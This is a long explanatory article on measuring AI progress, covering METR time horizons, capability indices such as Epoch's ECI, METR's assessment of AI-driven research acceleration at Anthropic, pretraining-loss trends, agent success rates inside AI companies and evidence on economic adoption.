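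People argued about those figures on the day tdo posted them. One reply cited the 25-minute horizon at 80% success as strong evidence against the *AI 2027* scenario, in which the horizon would reach four hours by the end of 2025. A reader could instead have cited the horizon at 50% success, a new record of more than two hours. Both figures were about 25% above the previous records, so GPT-5's improvement was about the same by either measure.

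An 80% success rate is still too low for many purposes. If the curve for GPT-5 held at much higher success rates, its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend but doesn't report them, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The relevant horizon may therefore be hours for a company that can easily check a model's work, but seconds for one that can't tolerate a mistake.

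A model can consistently complete some tasks at its 50% time horizon and consistently fail others of the same length. According to METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always completed about a third of the test tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Two engineers whose tasks take equally long could therefore form opposite opinions of GPT-5, both accurately reflecting their own experience.

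The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, though many people also take it for the time that a model can work without help. A model usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do a day of anyone's job, because METR compares models to a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor eight hours might therefore take less than an hour for the person who would normally do it.

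Estimates of the doubling time differ. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that it was about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 over the longer run. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, but not much. Five months later, METR's figures for the period since 2024, which included newer models, were 109 and 89 days. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months, but the 2025 paper's figure was seven. Four months is closer to the trend since 2023.

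### How well the tasks represent real work

Critics have long objected that METR's tasks are too tidy. METR has rated them on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the task. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the average score is 3.2 out of 16 and no task scores above 8. Real projects often have unclear goals, depend on other people, and have no program to score the result.

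METR accepts much of this. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. METR later found that scores dropped substantially when it judged a model's work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI companies' own data on real tasks show results far below those in the chart.

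In reply, METR points to the trend. In the 2025 study, success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of the task suite, and progress on the messier half showed no sign of leveling off. When METR applied the method to other fields, it again found exponential growth, though the horizons were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

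This is only a partial answer. Even the messier half of the tasks was fairly tidy, and Kwa and colleagues designed their checks to find large differences in trend, so the checks could have missed a moderate one. The trend also varies between benchmarks, with a doubling time shorter than seven months on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems. The November results on judgment leave open whether progress there follows the same curve with a delay or a different curve.

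*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and treats the horizon as a summary of one benchmark, not a fixed property of a model. Replacing the logistic curve with a formula in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take gave nearly the same ranking of models and horizons of similar size, so the ranking doesn't depend much on the logistic curve. But neither formula explains why models fail at longer tasks, so neither gives much reason to trust the curve for tasks longer than those tested.

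### Errors in the human times

Every horizon depends on how long people take to complete the tasks, and METR knows this less precisely than the chart suggests. For 29% of the 228 tasks, it had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst for long tasks, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 estimated to take eight hours or more.

The measured times could be wrong in either direction. METR thinks they are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about the task than a professional would in an ordinary job. But it also pays a bonus to whoever finishes fastest, which pushes the times down, and it leaves failed attempts out of the average, so if three engineers give up after ten hours and a fourth succeeds in six, the task counts as six hours long.

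In late November 2026, ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to see how much this uncertainty mattered. Accounting for failed attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer. If METR's times were all wrong by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could really be 7 hours or 37. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

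If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, then every model's horizon is also twice as long, and the whole line on the chart moves up without becoming steeper. The doubling time is wrong only if the errors change with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler identifies one way this could happen. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take a typical engineer. The published horizons of the newest models would then be too short, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. Testing this requires data that METR has not released.

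Even a precise doubling time does not prove that each doubling represents the same amount of progress. In October 2026, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian examined this using METR's results for 26 models. METR's formula assumes that a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount each time the time a human needs for it doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and their version more accurately predicted results that had not been used to fit it. METR had tried similar flexible curves without success, but it had fitted a separate curve to each model, while Nguyen and Fithian used one shape for all of them.

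They found that the assumption holds fairly well except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed most of this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so progress in those years may look faster on the chart than it was. This can't explain the growth since then, because horizons have been well above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential, and METR's method doesn't assume it, because the method doesn't use release dates to estimate horizons.

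The doubling time is thus much steadier than the horizon itself, provided that people compare the same tasks over the same years. This helps with forecasting. An error of a factor of 2.3 in today's horizon is only 1.2 doublings, so at the 3.6-month rate it changes the date at which models reach a working month by about four months. In the example that started from 12 hours, using the seven-month rate instead changed the date by 13 months. But a manager deciding whether to leave a model alone with a two-day job needs to know the horizon, which the chart shows only roughly.

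## Whether AI progress is speeding up

METR's doubling times come from one suite of tasks, mostly in software. To judge whether AI as a whole is speeding up, researchers combine many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model a single score. The research group Epoch AI publishes the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines 37 benchmarks, as Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

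A plain average of 37 scores would be misleading because few models have taken every test, the best models all do well on the older tests, and ten points on an easy test don't mean the same as ten points on a hard one.

### How a capability index works

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time, and places both on one scale. Epoch uses this formula:

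score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The curve has the same S-shape that METR uses for time horizons.

Suppose a model takes an easy benchmark and a hard one, both with an α of 1, and scores 82% and 18%. If the easy benchmark is set at zero on the scale, the formula puts the model at 1.5 and the hard benchmark at 3. A second model takes only the easy benchmark and scores 88%, which puts it at 2. A third takes only the hard one and scores 73%, which puts it at 4. The second and third models took no benchmark in common, but the index can still place the third 2 points ahead and predict that the second would score about 27% on the hard benchmark. With real data, a computer searches for the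 values that best reproduce the whole table of scores.

Because of these links, an index can remain useful after its benchmarks saturate. Researchers add a harder benchmark and use models tested on both to connect the old scores to the new ones.

The zero and the size of a point on Epoch's scale are conventions, like those of the Celsius scale. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it about 150, though the model hasn't changed. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean that a model is 50% better than one that scores 100.

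### What a change of scale can do

Nobody knows whether every index point is the same amount of extra capability, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat. With an α of 1, moving from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as one point, and so does moving from 88% to 95%, but only because of the formula used. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and rank the models in nearly the same order, but space them differently.

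The spacing matters a great deal to anyone looking for acceleration. In this invented example, two indices score the best model of each year.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index A | 100 | 104 | 108 | 116 | 124 |
| Index B | 100 | 108 | 116 | 124 | 132 |

Index B counts each point of Index A below 108 as two points and each point above 108 as one. The models rank in the same order on both indexes, but the speed of progress doubled after 2024 on Index A and stayed constant on Index B.

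Nguyen and Fithian found uneven spacing of this kind in METR's data, where 30-minute tasks were barely harder for models than two-minute tasks. Benchmark writers can also cause it. They aim for tests that separate current models from one another, so if their habits change, the slope of every index built from those tests could change in the same year. Two indices that change slope together are therefore weaker evidence of acceleration than they seem.

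Some claims hold on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. These include which of two models is better, when anyone first reached a given level, and therefore how many months one developer trails another. Speeds over the same stretch of the scale can also be compared. If one company takes twelve months to get from 120 to 130 and a rival takes six, the rival was twice as fast over that stretch on any such scale. But a company that takes twelve months to get from 120 to 130 and six to get from 130 to 140 may not have sped up, because the two ten-point gaps may not represent equal amounts of progress.

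A change of scale can explain a gradual bend in a trend more easily than a sudden break. Index B removes the break only because its exchange rate changes at exactly 108, the level models had reached when the break occurred. A smooth change of scale would stretch progress in the months just before and just after the break by almost the same factor, so the new pace would still be about twice the old one. This argument only works with several models close to the break, and there are rarely many.

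Comparing developers gives another check on whether the scale causes the bend. If it does, each company's trend should bend when its own models reach 108, whatever the date. If the trends all bend in the same month at different levels, the way people make AI has changed.

### The speedup of 2024

The current argument is about whether AI progress has sped up a second time. Epoch AI had already found one acceleration, with the best ECI score growing 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by about 40%, though Epoch AI dates that change to October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which reason at length before answering and which companies train with much more reinforcement learning.

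In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on that index stayed linear, possibly because companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on work under such limits. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

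An acceleration that appears mainly where companies direct their training is still real, but it is narrower than an acceleration of AI in general.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI progress has sped up again and whether AI is the cause. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's researchers were at Anthropic from mid-August until late October, working the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time posts. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount, AI use, both main stages of training, and the forecast performance of a future model.

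METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

METR's central estimate, which led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts, is that AI has recently been advancing twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR called it highly uncertain, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Almost all of the baseline period came after the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024, so the estimated doubling is on top of that acceleration.

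The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR calculated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look steeper than it was, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

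METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Working alone, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at the company described "signs of life".

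Readers can check little of the reasoning behind the 80%. According to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to protect information that could speed up its competitors. The removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

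The redacted evidence was also inconclusive. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, but Globaia notes that its view of those bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

METR disclosed other limits. Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

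The assessment did let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was defensible, but a reader would probably not have guessed from it that the figure was as high as 1.97.

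The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define a threshold of dramatic acceleration. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, thinks the company has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that models from July had already passed an early warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low.

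Because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, the company's figure could be above or below 2. Even an exact figure of 2 would depend on how the index spaces its points.

### One jump or a faster climb

The AECI figures could come from a single large step. Suppose a company's models normally gain 15 points a year, and one year a new family of models adds another 15. The company gains 30 points that year, twice as much as the year before, but the next year it gains 15 again.

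Claude Mythos Preview, released in spring 2026, could have been such a step. Soon afterward, Todd asked in an article whether the model broke the trend that had held since 2024, though he had no official Epoch score for it. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. A company can also produce a step by training one unusually large model, after which progress slows back to the rate at which its computing power grows.

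Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and had the same pace before and after. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, because they keep climbing steeply after the jump. Adding the newest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to METR's 1.9.

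That makes a single jump less likely, but the models after Mythos span only a few months, and Anthropic supplied the scores for the unreleased ones. Two readers could disagree simply over whether to count those scores.

### Easier gains from reinforcement learning

Progress can also speed up because researchers find a little-used method. If a company's training compute grows fivefold in a year, in line with the general trend, and the share that goes to reinforcement learning rises from 2% to 20%, the compute for reinforcement learning grows fiftyfold. That rate can't last long, because once the share reaches half, it can at most double again, and after that compute for reinforcement learning grows only as fast as total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the shorter doubling times since 2024, predicts for this reason that the pace of progress will fall back once reinforcement learning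 uses a sizable part of the compute budget.

METR found that training compute did not grow faster, but this doesn't rule out the possibility, because moving compute between training stages doesn't change the total. METR saw how much compute went to each stage and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but outsiders can't check that judgment.

The timing helps a little in judging whether reinforcement learning caused both accelerations. Reinforcement learning had been expanding since 2024, so it explains the first one well. To explain a second one starting in October 2025, it would have had to become even more productive than it was during METR's baseline period.

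### AI as a research worker

If AI does cause most of the speedup, it must be making researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra reasons that a model's capability depends on the computing power used in training and on how efficiently the training methods use it, and that researchers improve only the methods.

Suppose that compute and better methods each used to provide half of all progress. If compute still provides the same amount, methods must provide three times as much as before for total progress to double. If methods used to provide two-thirds, they must speed up 2.5 times. Cotra allows for other causes of some of the acceleration and uses a range of 2 to 3.

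Researchers need computing power as well as labor to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, the rate at which people find better methods rises with the square root of their labor, so doubling that rate takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times the labor, as if each researcher did ten days' work in a day. Anthropic's staff informally estimate the speedup at about twelve times.

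The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same calculation would give four if AI's contribution had only doubled the pace of new methods and ideas had not yet become much harder to find. People are also poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them.

The lower end of METR's range would change the conclusion more. If total progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the change, AI alone multiplies the pace by about 2^0.8, or 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. They calculate that this puts the real world five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. If total progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the same calculation gives 1.2. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so the low end would be consistent with his expectations.

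### Faster research and runaway research

People who accept METR's central estimate still disagree about what comes next. Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought separates two conclusions that readers had conflated. One is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, and the other is that progress will then keep accelerating without any increase in computing power. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the evidence strong for earlier automation and moderate for self-sustaining acceleration.

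AI progress can sustain its own acceleration only if better models do more research and that research produces still better models in less time each round. If the first round takes twelve months, the second eight and the third a little over five, the acceleration is sustaining itself. If the rounds take six months, then seven, then eight, AI has made research faster than it used to be, but each round of improvement is slower than the last.

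Davidson looks at each link in this loop separately. He finds that the link from a better model to more research labor is much stronger than he had thought, because about two years' worth of index growth brought a very large increase in labor.

The one link Davidson still doubts is from more labor to more research, because extra labor may sit idle until there are computers free to run experiments. In his first version, on November 12, he wrote that the doubling ruled out the strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. Six days later he wrote only that it counted against the most extreme view, that extra labor barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. A bottleneck that appears at several times today's pace of progress would not have shown up yet.

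The last link runs from research effort to better models. If some of the recent speedup came from easier gains, a given amount of effort now produces more progress than he had assumed, so this link is a bit stronger too. A skeptic who doubts that AI contributed much to the speedup therefore can't dismiss the whole loop, because whatever made progress faster strengthened at least one link, unless it was hiring or extra computing power for experiments.

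Davidson concludes that it could go either way, and he is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project. His question has one advantage over the argument about AECI: the answer doesn't depend on the units of the index. If the points are rescaled so that a year of research yields twice as many, each point adds half as much labor, so the rescaling doesn't affect whether labor grows faster and faster.

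### A much sharper break in pretraining loss

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a measure of progress based on pretraining loss rather than benchmarks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. The loss is the model's average error on text it has not seen, so lower is better. Researchers often report it as log-perplexity, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next.

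In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR note with Tom Cunningham, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the figures for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a new model assigned to the right answer rose by about 2% a year before the break and by about 17% a year after it.

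Capability scores point to a much smaller change. Even on AECI, Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of about 2, not 7.

The most likely reason is that loss and the indices measure models at different stages. Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. Benchmarks test the finished model. Figures from Kaplan's article, which the Japanese news site oaoage collected in a table, show how much the two measures can differ.

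| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss hardly changed. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored below both o1 and o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss as one another but scored 130, 133 and 140.

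An index can therefore climb steadily while the source of the gains changes. Reinforcement learning may have provided most of the growth in 2024 and 2025, when loss fell slowly, and pretraining may have taken over part of it in 2026. Progress would then appear to accelerate dramatically when measured by loss alone, but its pace would change little when measured by the index.

The size of the break is still puzzling. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its index score was 10 points higher. If every 0.028 fall in loss added 10 points, a year of progress at the new rate would add more than 50, over twice the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Either a fall in loss now adds much less capability than this calculation assumes, or companies have not yet turned the better pretrained models into better finished ones.

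A third possibility is that newer models trained on more material like the test text, which OpenAI took from its own code. Their loss would then drop faster on this text than on others. Companies could test this by all measuring loss on the same fresh text from many fields. Each company currently uses its own test text, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not their levels.

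### Observations that would decide between the explanations

Models released over the next year will test some of the explanations. If Mythos was a one-time jump, AECI will return to its old slope. If reinforcement learning explains the speedup, progress should slow as reinforcement learning's share of compute levels off, even while companies use more AI in their research. If better pretraining is about to reach finished models, the indices should start to climb much faster within months.

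A slowdown in AI progress would be easier to interpret than two more years of rapid progress, which could mean that AI is speeding up research or that researchers have found another easy source of gains.

Comparing companies would help show whether the speedup comes from reinforcement learning or from AI labor. Most developers know about reinforcement learning, but only a few have internal models as strong as Anthropic's. If AI labor is the cause, the companies with the best internal models should speed up most. METR's figures of 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers fit that pattern, but they also fit the two explanations that METR gave. A company could test this more directly by having some research teams work without its newest models for a few months, but few would volunteer while racing their competitors.

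The problem of units has a partial solution as well. Researchers can fix a level of capability, such as GPT-5's score, and measure how much computing power it takes to train a model that reaches it, rather than how many points the best model gained. Computing power has a true zero and equal units. If the amount needed falls by a factor of three in one year and by a factor of nine in the next, training methods are improving faster, whichever scale is used to measure capability. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted them.

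## How test results relate to real work and the economy

Even a perfect measure of how fast models improve would not show how soon those improvements will affect work and the economy. A test score shows capability, but before that capability changes much, a model has to work reliably on messy tasks with vague instructions and no program to check the answer. A company then has to build the model into a product that people will pay for, and the buyers have to reorganize their work around it. National output changes only after a great many buyers have done so.

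Reorganizing is often slow because speeding up one part of a job does little for the rest. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster, the speedup of the whole job is:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If a team spends half its time writing code and learns to write it ten times faster, it finishes its projects only 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double its speed. Reviews, meetings and approvals take up the remaining time, and an AI company can't change those for its customers.

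### AI agents at work inside AI companies

The most detailed evidence on unscripted work comes from the AI companies themselves, whose researchers use agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company measures the agents' success. For each task in researchers' sessions with coding agents, an AI classifier estimates how long a person would have taken and assesses whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome.

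A November report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), updated the results using a revised method. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

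OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which could greatly affect the overall success rate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers delegated only these two tasks, raising the share of monitoring from one-fifth to two-fifths would lift the overall rate from 36% to 47% with no change in the models. Changes in delegation can also lower the rate, because people who come to trust an agent give it harder jobs. The gap between tasks also allows very different headlines. The Rundown AI led with the figure of nearly half, while Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported the failures in software engineering alongside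 the successes.

OpenAI's researchers make heavy use of agents even though they fail more than half the time. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, though part of the rise may come from more expensive models. Delegating a three-hour task with a 46% chance of success saves 1.4 hours on average. If writing the instructions and checking the result take half an hour, delegating still saves time, provided that the check catches the failures. The benefit is smaller when failures are hard to spot, and some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment.

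Another measure is the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that it does most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, though some of the ratings come from Claude itself. But Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although AI was automating some parts of it.

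Google and OpenAI could both be right even if their agents were equally good, because OpenAI counted finished tasks while Google judged the whole process. The whole process speeds up much less than its fastest parts.

### The gap between benchmarks and internal tasks

The futurist Ramez Naam compared the internal data with the time horizons that benchmarks imply. He calculates that, at 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam concludes that the best-known charts badly mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

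Naam estimated the longer horizons in this comparison by converting the matching models' Epoch index scores into METR-style horizons; METR did not measure them directly. A second comparison uses the best models available on September 1, which have an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, and gives even larger ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. These figures imply benchmark horizons of between six and seven hours for the matched models.

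One of the three objections Naam's article considers is that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for the conversion. But in its own November tests, METR measured a horizon of about a working week at 50% success, which would be roughly eight hours at 80% if the usual ratio between the two holds. That is close to Naam's figure for the matched models, so the conversion explains little of the 33-fold gap. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. This could explain part of the ratios of 133 and 177, but not those of 33 and 41, which compare matched models.

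The objection that some of the internal tasks are impossible is stronger. If nobody could do 15% of what researchers ask for, because the data is missing or the idea is wrong, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% of all tasks. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, that would cut the 80% horizon to less than a fifth of its length but shorten the 50% horizon by only about a third.

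METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR's outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a task would take an OpenAI researcher, correcting for this difference alone would shrink the 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Ordinary imprecision in METR's times matters less. ErnestScribbler calculated it as a factor of 2.3, which would leave a gap of at least 14-fold.

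The choice of 80% also makes a large difference. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's published success rates, with each band represented by its middle on a logarithmic scale, gives these rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The internal horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, not far behind METR's 3.6 months. The horizon at 80% success barely grew, as Naam observed for June to October. However, the 80% horizons are far below the shortest tasks used in this calculation, so small changes in the results can shift them substantially. If agents had completed 33% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would rise by half to 24 minutes, even though the agents had done worse.

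Naam's comparison gives managers good reason to check agents' work even on jobs much shorter than the agents' benchmark horizons. It is much weaker evidence that AI progress is slow.

### Trials with software developers

A randomized trial can show how long the same people would have taken without AI, which company data can't. METR ran one in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. When allowed to use AI, they took 19% longer, though they believed afterward that it had made them about 20% faster.

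The trial was good evidence against judging AI tools by benchmarks or by users' impressions, but it tested models that are now nearly two years old. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December 2025 to February 2026, describes a follow-up in which newer models appeared to speed developers up materially. METR thinks the true effect was probably larger than in the raw data, because some developers refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. They expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it by hand. If AI halves the time for only half of a developer's tasks and the developer withholds those, the trial will find no effect.

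Many developers now also run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task a poor measure. If an agent takes 90 minutes on a task a developer could do in an hour, four agents working in parallel can finish four such tasks in 90 minutes, compared with four hours for the developer alone. Each task takes longer, but the developer gets through the work 2.7 times as fast. At OpenAI, more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable and is looking for alternatives, such as analyzing transcripts of agents' work.

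### Firms, output and jobs

Price is less of an obstacle to AI products than it was for most earlier technologies. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over three years, or roughly 13-fold a year. The price of DNA sequencing fell only a quarter as fast. Near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, according to the same newsletter.

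According to the Census Bureau, just under a quarter of American businesses used AI in early October. At the recent pace, the share will reach half in a little over three years. But a firm counts as a user even if only one employee drafts letters with a chatbot, so the figure is weak evidence of how many firms have reorganized around AI.

If AI cuts the time needed for 10% of the work in 25% of the economy by 20%, it saves about 0.5% of total working time. Economists would struggle to distinguish a gain that small from ordinary fluctuations in national productivity statistics.

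Customer spending on AI is also still small relative to the whole economy. Stewart puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion and OpenAI's at $40 billion. Their combined revenue equals about a third of 1% of US output, and some of it comes from abroad. The benefits may be larger than the revenue, since customers presumably get more value than they pay for.

GDP and profits can both be poor measures of AI's usefulness. Building a data center adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it, though the imported chips inside have no net effect because statisticians count them as investment and then subtract them as imports. Growth during a construction boom is therefore weak evidence that AI makes workers more productive. Profits can understate AI's usefulness. If every law firm drafts contracts in half the time, competition may push down fees until clients get most of the gain and the firms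 earn no more than before.

The employment figures have a similar weakness. Last winter, 95.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed the size of their workforce, but that figure counts each firm once, whether it employed five people or fifty thousand. A company that used AI instead of hiring ten graduates can also truthfully report no change. The figure is good evidence against widespread layoffs at that time, but poor evidence about hiring.

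### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an influential account by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts the gap between fast-improving models and slow-changing economic statistics. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor.

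Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, innovation and adoption. Invention produces new AI methods, innovation turns them into products, and adoption is the decision to use those products. Each has its own limits on speed, so faster invention need not speed up the other two. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a general-purpose technology affects society only once it has spread through the productive parts of the economy. Earlier technologies of this kind spread slowly and unevenly, and they expect AI to do the same. They conclude that the largest economic and social effects will take decades and that people will have time to adapt.

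Narayanan and Kapoor's account allows for fast growth in capability. It describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and they don't claim that progress will stop there. Neither an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis nor a steeper rise in a capability index would therefore refute their account. They describe it as the median outcome and put no probabilities on it.

The comparison with earlier technologies is easier to criticize. People could use chatbots without new cables being laid to every house, and the price of using AI fell faster than any other price in Epoch AI's comparison. First use of AI is spreading over years rather than decades. But factories also bought electric motors long before they rebuilt their production lines around them, so quick first use is compatible with a slow transformation. The figures available in late 2026 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the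 economy fairly well, though there has been less than two years of evidence to test it against.

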